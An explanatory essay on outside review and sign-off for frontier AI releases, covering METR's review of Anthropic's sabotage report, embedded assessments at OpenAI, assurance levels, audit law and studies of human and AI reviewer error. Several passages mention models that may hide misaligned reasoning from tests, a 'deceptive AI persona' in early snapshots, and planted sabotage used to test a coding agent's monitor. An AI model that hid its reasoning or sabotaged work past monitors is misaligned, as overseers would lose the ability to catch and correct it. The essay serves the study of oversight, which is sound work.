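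METR agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with Anthropic mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a model with deceptive motives would reveal them, partly because it would have to work out its plans in writing. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never became obvious in the tests. It considered this unlikely, based on earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, and lowered its confidence only slightly.

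Some of METR's smaller objections show what a fresh reader notices. Anthropic had cited Opus 4's weakness against jailbreaks as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR replied that this was barely evidence, since a model can be easy to trick and still very capable. METR also thought Opus 4 might reliably finish programming tasks of an hour or more with a very expensive set-up, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts.

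Anthropic revised its report in response. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Some of the final issues were new, so the drop slightly understates the changes. In one case, METR had not examined the training itself, but its questions led Anthropic to check and discover that its staff had misunderstood one another about how the training might make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Prompting such checks may be the most useful thing this kind of review can do.

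The method has an obvious limit. METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist early on, and the answers remain unpublished. It followed up on several points that it could not settle from the report:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors;
- a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early snapshots of the model, and what staff did about it;
- how much effective compute had grown between models;
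- how far training might have put pressure on the model's written reasoning;
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence it relied on.

Anthropic answered METR's questions in writing and on calls, and for many claims METR had to assume that the answers were given in good faith. METR acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. For example, a company that had silenced a whistleblower would be unlikely to disclose it when asked about whistleblowing.

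METR compared the full report with the public version and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in place. It judged the redactions reasonable because they covered matters such as training methods that could help competitors. Only a few affected METR's conclusions, mainly redactions of figures comparing Opus 4 with an earlier model and with Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic said publicly that it had given an outside party an estimate of the growth in effective compute. The estimate itself is still not public.

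In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two successive versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR received five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, on the dangers of automating research. Each time, METR recorded which draft it had read and promised another review if the published text differed in ways that affected its opinion. This is a sensible precaution because a draft can change after it is reviewed, just as a model can change after an early checkpoint is tested.

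### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic has since written rules for such reviews, but they rarely require one. Unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review, version 3.4 of the company's policy requires a full one only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has dramatically accelerated, probably because AI is automating the research. In other cases, Anthropic promises to "work toward" regular outside review, and it describes the whole practice as an experiment.

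The rules on who may do the work are much firmer. Reviewers must know how dangerous-capability tests can mislead, and must have reasons to be candid. A team does not qualify if its revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They also can't be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at Anthropic. The Trust must approve the choice, so management can't choose a reviewer alone.

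Reviewers see the report with only the cuts that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. They must keep confidential information to themselves but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

The weak point of the outside review is its timing. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments can arrive as late as 37 days after the directors received the report. By then, executives have already approved it, and the public may have been using the models for months. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust look at the report. Until it does, reviewers can correct the record and influence later decisions, but their comments will come too late to affect the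 current one.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it kept the main procedural commitments in its policy. This audit covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor could find that a Risk Report reached the Trust, or that an evaluation was three days late, as one was in 2024, but would not assess whether Anthropic had judged the risk correctly.

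Such an audit is useful because it checks for approvals like those Helen Toner found to be missing at OpenAI in 2022, and an auditor could have found that they were missing without knowing much about AI. The main difficulty is that the company writes the rules. An auditor can easily check whether the company met a deadline, but would struggle to show that it broke a promise to report changes "generally" in the next Risk Report.

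### Three weeks inside OpenAI

Reviewers who have to take a company's answers on trust will want to see its systems. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to try this from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to CNA, a Singapore news broadcaster, the two could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises.

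Two outside groups found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed all those affecting the safeguards in use, but the groups had not verified the fixes. A fix can fail or create a new weakness, and the outsiders best placed to notice had already left. It would be better to agree before a review begins that the reviewers will return to check the fixes.

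OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public received a broad summary, which METR and Redwood had agreed to in advance. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary. Reviewers in some earlier evaluations could disclose such redactions, but METR and Redwood could not do so independently in this one. They said they expected more transparency in future.

An attacker could use an account of unfixed weaknesses, so there are good reasons to keep it private. Those reasons don't justify hiding the fact that something was redacted. The outsiders at OpenAI saw far more of the company's systems than METR saw of Anthropic's in its review, but they could tell the public less about them.

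Two outside researchers found in three weeks what OpenAI's own staff had missed. This is strong evidence for letting outsiders inspect from inside the company, though it gives little indication of how many other weaknesses remain. The researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked, so some of their conclusions may have been out of date before they finished.

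### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups for a first phase. ITPro reports that OpenAI also linked the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls. Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length.

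| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, on agreed claims |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only, with a second assessment, of monitoring, still to be agreed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with no public results about internal-only models |
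| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The four tasks differ in how much the public can learn from them. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, sample checkpoints, and read records of what the monitors flagged, so it has a fair chance of finding problems there that OpenAI's tests missed. Transluce's task is to review the tests rather than the model, and it may discover that good scores came from tests that left out an important kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second stage of about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would learn how test results affect release decisions. That would be direct evidence of whether OpenAI's reviews can stop a model's release.

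Goodfire's researchers may well make training safer, but their work looks more like technical help than outside review. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than \$5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

Apollo has published the most about its terms. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the researchers will see relevant code, data and results from training runs, including the available reasoning and rewards, and can question models at intermediate stages of training. Their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose its intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything just because it looks bad.

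OpenAI also selects the staff Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If someone not on the list approaches an assessor, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before the two discuss anything of substance.

Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. Otherwise, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to formally confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but cannot disclose that the monitor was off.

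There is a reasonable case for attestation, because an engineer's informal remark may be wrong, and a formal statement makes the company answerable if it is false. But attestation also gives OpenAI a say over which remarks become evidence. Apollo's right to report a refusal makes this tolerable, since repeated refusals would look bad even if nobody knew the reasons for them.

OpenAI may also remove confidential material from Apollo's two planned reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the cuts affect a reader's ability to judge its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential. They are a clear improvement on the July pilot.

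### Does this count as an employee's access?

Many AI safety researchers said it did not. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. Employees learn from Slack what their colleagues are worried about, which often helps them find the right question to ask.

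Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI also saw the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outsiders investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also know better than most people what outsiders can find there.

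Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The article also points to a footnote in which OpenAI admitted that METR's task is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted a broad survey of misalignment, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying it.

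Mowshowitz also objects that none of the four assessors checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This may be the most important objection for sign-off, because all four could finish their work without asking whether anyone approved a release and who it was.

OpenAI has responded that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. AI companies also worry that evaluators could pass secrets to competitors.

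The worry about leaks is legitimate and justifies company laptops, escorts and strict confidentiality, but it is a much weaker reason for choosing who may talk to the assessors. Assessors who have already seen training data and unreleased models could leak only slightly more after hearing an engineer complain about a test, so the approved list limits what they learn more than what they could leak.

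By December, Apollo was complaining about its access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is right, Apollo can't say much about internal use, one of the four areas it had set out to study. Transluce also said its access was not comparable to an employee's. The two groups best placed to judge agree that Altman's promise remains unfulfilled.

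Anthropic had promised employee-level access first. Its written rules from July 2026 are stricter than OpenAI's about who may choose a reviewer, but less strict about what a reviewer may publish. They provide for a reviewer to read a Risk Report and ask questions, not to search code or logs, so on their own they don't deliver the access Anthropic promised in September. Anthropic has given outsiders access before, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on an exercise in which outsiders embedded at the company tested its defences.

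That report is also a model for avoiding pressure from launch dates. Several companies gave METR their most capable internal models, along with the models' raw reasoning and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which private facts it could disclose, and then wrote one public report covering them all. It designed the exercise to repeat at intervals and not to coincide with releases, so no launch has to wait for the result. The drawback is that an assessment on its own timetable may miss an important change.

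GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate a serious finding. The assessments would cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the alignment of the models. OpenAI's first phase touches on most of these subjects, but in separate projects with end dates. Apollo's presence would therefore not benefit a model that OpenAI starts training the week after Apollo leaves.

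### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to private information. They offer a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for comparing audits by how much confidence each can support.

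At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. In January 2026 the authors described this as the highest level reached in practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation. The authors set this as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any important deception by the company.

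METR's 2025 review of Anthropic fits AAL-1 fairly well. METR saw private evidence and asked hard questions, but much of its confidence depended on Anthropic's answers. The METR and Redwood pilot is harder to place. Its researchers could look at the code themselves, which is closer to AAL-2, but they covered a small part of the company and left before checking the repairs. OpenAI's newer assessments are also deep but narrow, and the attestation rule makes them partly dependent on company statements again. Anthropic's procedural audit covers the organisation, but only whether it followed its rules. A company could probably reach AAL-2 by combining inspections like these with an audit of how it makes decisions, as long as one auditor had the authority to follow a problem from one area into another.

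As part of the scale, Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Under this rule, parts of the July pilot's assessment would have expired once OpenAI changed its monitoring. The rule would also stop companies from citing an old review in support of a new model.

Several of the paper's more than forty authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would get more work if companies adopted the paper's proposals. But the authors also propose a safeguard against poor audits, an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. It would be modeled on the body that the United States set up to oversee accountants after Enron.

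### Audits that the law requires

Under California's SB 53, large developers have to disclose the role of outside evaluators but don't have to use any. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a third-party audit every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI generally have to let independent evaluators test their most capable models, but the Code doesn't require an audit of the company. The testing requirement has exceptions, such as when a developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

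The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo a yearly independent audit of whether they met their obligations. Auditors can't charge a fee that depends on the result, sell the company related services in the year before or after the audit, or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. Some conflict of interest remains, because the company still chooses and pays its auditor. But a company that rejects an auditor's recommendation has to explain why in writing and say what it did instead. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such duty towards the assessors they invite in.

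## How well human reviewers find problems

Reviewers inside and outside a company both read the evidence for a change and try to notice what is wrong with it. There is little direct evidence of how often they succeed when the change is to an AI model. But psychologists, radiologists and software researchers have measured people doing comparable work, and their results give some idea of how much assurance a sign-off provides.

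### What one approval is worth

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake: approving a harmful change or rejecting a sound one. Suppose 5 percent of proposed changes are harmful, and a reviewer rejects 60 percent of the harmful ones and 10 percent of the sound ones. Of 1,000 proposals, 50 are harmful. The reviewer stops 30 of these and approves the other 20, along with 855 sound changes. The chance that an approved change is harmful is then

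$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.4}{0.05 \times 0.4 + 0.95 \times 0.9} \approx 0.023$$

or about 2.3 percent. The reviewer also rejects 95 sound changes, so about three in four rejections are mistakes. Engineers will mostly know this reviewer as someone who blocks good work, and may press for fewer objections, even though the review has more than halved the risk.

Requiring approval from a second, equally skilled reviewer lowers the risk from 2.3 percent to about 1 percent if the two make mistakes independently, but leaves it unchanged if they make exactly the same mistakes. With a single reviewer who rejects only 5 percent of harmful changes and 1 percent of sound ones, the risk is 4.8 percent.

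| Review of 1,000 proposals | Harmful changes approved | Sound changes rejected | Chance that an approved change is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 5 percent |
| One reviewer who approves nearly everything | 48 | 10 | 4.8 percent |
| One careful reviewer | 20 | 95 | 2.3 percent |
| Two careful reviewers, same mistakes | 20 | 95 | 2.3 percent |
| Two careful reviewers, independent mistakes | 8 | 181 | 1 percent |

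Even reviewers who never talk to each other will miss some of the same problems, because some are harder to see than others. Suppose that half of 50 harmful changes are obvious and half are subtle, and that each of two reviewers catches 95 percent of the obvious ones and 25 percent of the subtle ones. Each reviewer catches 60 percent overall. Nearly everything the first reviewer misses is subtle, so the second catches little of it. About 14 harmful changes get past both reviewers, compared with 8 if every change were equally hard to spot.

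Shared mistakes also make reviewers look better than they are. A company can estimate how many harmful changes its reviewers miss by using a method ecologists use to count fish. If two reviewers each find 30 harmful changes and 18 of these are the same, each has found 60 percent of what the other found. If their mistakes are independent, each has probably found about 60 percent of the total, which would then be about 50. But with the mixture of obvious and subtle faults, about 24 of the changes they find would be the same. The same calculation then gives a total of 37 or 38, of which they have found 36 between them. The company would conclude that they had missed only one or two harmful changes, when they had missed 14 of the 50.

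A more reliable method is to plant faults among the proposals and count how many the reviewers find, as staff did with sabotage to test the coding agent's monitor in the earlier example. Some of the planted faults have to be subtle.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

Reviewers also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. In a 2005 simulation of airport baggage screening by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. One explanation is that people who almost always answer "nothing there" begin to give that answer too quickly.

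*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites the same effect in trained professionals, namely radiologists and airport security officers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* also suggests it. Radiologists in that study read screening images from a collection with an unusually high share of cancers. They found markedly more of the cancers than the original screening had, and raised more false alarms. Rarity may not explain all of the difference, since a false alarm in a study doesn't worry a real patient.

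The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but it also produced more false alarms. In the breast-screening experiment, planting extra targets did no better than screening each image twice.

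Reviewers are in a similar position at a company whose changes are nearly all harmless. The miss rates don't apply directly, because looking for a weapon in a picture takes seconds and reading a safety case can take days, but reviewers probably also miss more problems when problems are rare. Giving them more time may not be enough if they expect to find nothing. It would be worth having them practise regularly on old changes, many of them known to be bad, and telling them afterwards what they missed.

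### Following wrong advice

Reviewers increasingly see an AI system's opinion before they form their own. Automation bias is the tendency to favour such advice even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

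When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80 percent of the ratings right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got 20 percent right, moderately experienced ones 25 percent and very experienced ones 46 percent.

These drops probably overstate the problem in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured responses to advice that was only presented as coming from an AI. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every image, so the drop combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice.

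In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then read them again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI product. Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixated slightly less often on those images when they used the AI.

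The readers did better when the AI raised a false alarm, correctly clearing 39 percent of those healthy cases, up from 21 percent without AI. They were apparently willing to question a warning but took the lack of one as reassurance. The study was small, with ten readers and 14 missed cancers, and the researchers urged caution, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Still, the result is worrying for sign-off, because the harmful changes that matter most are those that no automated check has flagged.

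False alarms can mislead people too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are weakened blood vessels, in brain scans. At spots where the AI raised a false alarm, the three least experienced radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced were certain in 19 of 30 either way. But the AI also raised the share of real aneurysms that the whole group found from 88 to 97 percent.

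Two of these radiologists said the legal risk would make them feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted. Release reviewers may face the same pressure. A sensible reviewer will often agree with an automated check if overruling it could end their career and agreeing with it is always defensible.

A small study led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, gives only weak support to the common suggestion that people should make their own assessment before they see the machine's. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 examinations, and the researchers secretly altered 30 percent of the AI's recommendations. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 36 percent of cases when they saw it first, and switched from a correct assessment to the AI's wrong one in 34 percent when they had already made their own.

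Both figures fell to 17 or 18 percent when the radiologists saw heatmaps of the image regions that had influenced the AI. But they always used the heatmaps in the last of three sessions, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane still advises residents to form their own reading first, and warns that a heatmap can make a wrong answer more convincing. Writing down a first opinion also lets anyone see later when the AI changed it and whether the change was for the better.

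Training alone doesn't stop people from being misled by AI errors. NEJM Clinician describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who got error-free suggestions.

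### What code reviewers find

Software companies have long approved changes one at a time through code review, in which a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change before it enters the shared code. Someone at xAI bypassed this step in May 2025 when changing Grok's system prompt.

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*, studied code review at Microsoft. Of 873 developers and testers who answered a survey, 44 percent named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. The researchers also sorted 570 comments from 200 review discussions by subject. Only 14 percent were about defects, and most of these concerned small logical errors, such as an unusual case the author had overlooked. Five comments, fewer than 1 percent, were about security. The largest group, 29 percent, was about improvements such as making the code easier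 to read.

The interviews help explain the gap. Reviewers often struggled to understand the change, and some admitted that they looked only for obvious bugs when the code was unfamiliar. One senior developer had seen colleagues comment on formatting while missing a security problem.

These figures don't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many defects there were. Code review also has other benefits, such as spreading knowledge of the code through a team. But the study is a good reason not to judge a review by its number of comments. A reviewer could make thirty corrections to the wording of a safety case without asking whether the tests support the claim. Companies can reduce this risk by giving each reviewer one specific question and choosing people who already know that part of the system.

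### Green's case against human oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, draws a much harsher conclusion from similar evidence. He surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, such as software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement.

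Green argues that people can't reliably provide any of these protections. An official who approves everything can satisfy a ban on fully automated decisions. When judges override the software, they often do so in harmful ways, such as detaining people it recommended for release. Explaining how an algorithm works can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Agencies also ask their staff to catch an algorithm's mistakes, even though they adopted the algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do.

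He also argues that requiring oversight can make matters worse, because it gives people the confidence to adopt a flawed system and someone to blame when it fails. Detroit police arrested an innocent man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers had made mistakes, but the chief and the vendors had chosen to give them the system. A company could use a reviewer in the same way, by giving them an hour to approve a complicated change and then blaming them for signing off if it does harm.

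*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) is more hopeful. It proposes that oversight is effective when the person responsible has the power to avert the risk, knows when and how to do so, is in control of their own actions, and wants to prevent the harm. The testers who found the April 2025 version of GPT-4o slightly off met some of these conditions, but OpenAI could overrule them.

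Air traffic control shows what the conditions require in practice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes controllers who know their airspace well, can ignore an AI recommendation at once, and can switch off a system that malfunctions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training people on cases where the machine is known to be wrong, and letting them override it without harm to their careers when managers measure how much work gets done.

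Green is right that these conditions don't guarantee good results. The physicians with 20 hours of training were free to ignore ChatGPT, and the experienced mammogram readers were free to disagree with their AI. Both groups did worse when the AI was wrong. But Green accepts that some measures can help, such as asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's, and he cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The remaining disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. Green thinks that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that its form of oversight works, and the public should be able to review the evidence.

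His evidence is about people who check individual decisions, such as whether to detain a defendant. Approving a model release is more like the institutional review he recommends instead. His demand for proof applies to both. A company that cites its reviewers as a safeguard should be able to say what share of planted faults they find under normal workloads.

### When AI writes most of the code

A reviewer's error rate is likely to rise if the number of changes grows faster than the time available to read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it means accepting it. The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests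 by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 percent of new pull requests as AI-authored.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times its level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
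|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| An automated AI review | 19 percent | 84 percent |
| A human review with a written comment | 39 percent | 21 percent |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50 percent | about 50 percent |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and handled the extra work with quick approvals. But an approval without comment isn't always careless, since a small, correct change may not need any. AI-authored changes also took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to merging than comparable changes written by people, and reviewers commented on them slightly more.

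The thinner review did not produce a visible drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden decline, but warn that such measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. An undiscovered security hole, for instance, wouldn't lead anyone to undo the change. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, so results may differ elsewhere.

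Some companies have concluded that people should stop reviewing code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the software company StrongDM forbids human review in its instructions to AI agents. Other companies insist that a person must control the final merge. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. This seems better than requiring a human signature on everything, because approval from reviewers who have no time to read a change adds almost no protection and hides the fact that nobody read it.

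### Do AI reviewers make the same mistakes?

An AI reviewer can work through a long queue without fatigue, but it adds little if it misses the same faults as the model that wrote the change. There is good evidence that language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, so using the best available models as author and reviewer may make their mistakes less independent than one would expect.

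Adding more AI reviewers helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. If every pair of $n$ judges has the same correlation $\rho$, they carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. For ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, this gives about 3.5, which is the researchers' own estimate. However many judges a company adds, the number can't exceed 1/0.21, or a little under five. Ignoring the shared errors had practical consequences. In up to 28 percent of comparisons between two systems, it made one look significantly better when the corrected analysis did not.

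Changing the type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models built specifically for judging, and found that both tended to get the same questions wrong, even when they came from different companies. The cause is unclear, because the models may have learned similar patterns from similar data, but human raters also disagreed on some of the questions.

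These experiments compared models that answer or grade the same questions. None measured how often an AI reviewer misses a harmful change that another AI has written. A reviewer may well do better than the author if it has different information, for instance because it can run the code. A company could test its AI reviewer on real faults that its author model made and people later caught, and count how many the reviewer finds. Faults invented by people would be less informative, because the author model might never make them.

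### Approving a summary

In many companies, the last step will be for a person to read an AI reviewer's summary and approve the change. Suppose the AI examines thousands of test conversations, writes a page about them, and recommends release. A manager who reads only that page can check the reasoning but can't discover a fault that the AI overlooked. A dissenter who sees only the evidence selected by a safety case's author has the same problem.

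If the manager approves whatever the AI reviewer recommends, the risk stays at 2.3 percent, assuming the reviewer rejects 60 percent of harmful changes and 10 percent of sound ones, as in the earlier example. The record shows two approvals even though only one review took place. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people who judge the output of an AI system they know is usually right, and concluded that meaningfully helping them is difficult. A manager who has seen a hundred accurate summaries is in the same position when the next one leaves something out.

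To provide a second check, the manager has to look at material that the AI did not select. If the overlooked fault appears in 2 percent of the test conversations, a random sample of 50 has about a 64 percent chance of including at least one example. The manager still has to recognise the fault, and should read the sample before the summary to avoid starting with the AI's conclusion in mind. Reading fifty conversations might take an afternoon. If the company can't spare the time, the approval should say that the manager read only the summary.

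## How disagreement is recorded and what follows

The person with the authority to approve a change may overrule a reviewer who has found a real fault, because they know something the reviewer doesn't or are more willing to take the risk. A dispute record is a written record of the objection, the reply and the decision, so that others can find out later what the company knew when it went ahead.

### What goes into the record

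Take the coding agent from the earlier safety case, whose monitor staff had tested by planting 100 sabotage attempts. If one engineer objected to the approval on 2 March, the record might read as follows:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Objection | The monitor checks one task at a time, so it may miss sabotage spread over several |
| Evidence | All 100 planted attempts took place within a single task |
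| Predicted harm | A 10 percent chance that staff find such sabotage in the company's code by 2 June |
| Reply | The agent keeps no memory between tasks, which makes this unlikely, but staff will plant 20 attempts of the new kind to check |
| Decision | Approved over the objection, with the approver's name and the date |
| Look again | 16 March, when the results of the 20 attempts are due |

The prediction lets people check the objection against what later happens. They can't do that with "I am uncomfortable with this", though it may be honest and worth recording. Without a set review date, the engineer has to be the one to reopen the argument with the people who have just rejected it.

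People can write a dispute record without accusing anyone, since two competent people can read the same results and disagree. A complaint usually concerns how someone has treated the person complaining, while a whistleblower report alleges wrongdoing and often bypasses the managers involved. Meeting minutes are closer to a dispute record, but people mostly write them to record decisions. In this example, "The group discussed monitoring and approved the agent" would be accurate minutes but would leave out the objection.

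### The night before the Challenger launch

The written approval for the last flight of the space shuttle Challenger hid an objection in this way. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, heard that the launch site would be below freezing overnight. They feared that the cold would make the rubber O-rings in the booster joints too stiff to seal them. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol advised NASA not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

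NASA officials on the call disputed this. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued for delay again and stopped when they saw they weren't persuading anyone. A senior manager told the head of engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Four managers then decided to recommend the launch, without polling the engineers.

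NASA wanted the new recommendation in writing. Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, refused to sign it, so a vice-president in Utah signed and faxed it. In the fax, Thiokol acknowledged that the O-rings would be colder and harder than before, called the temperature data inconclusive and recommended launching. The company left out that it had given the opposite advice earlier that evening and that its engineers still objected. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute. The next morning a booster joint leaked hot gas, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

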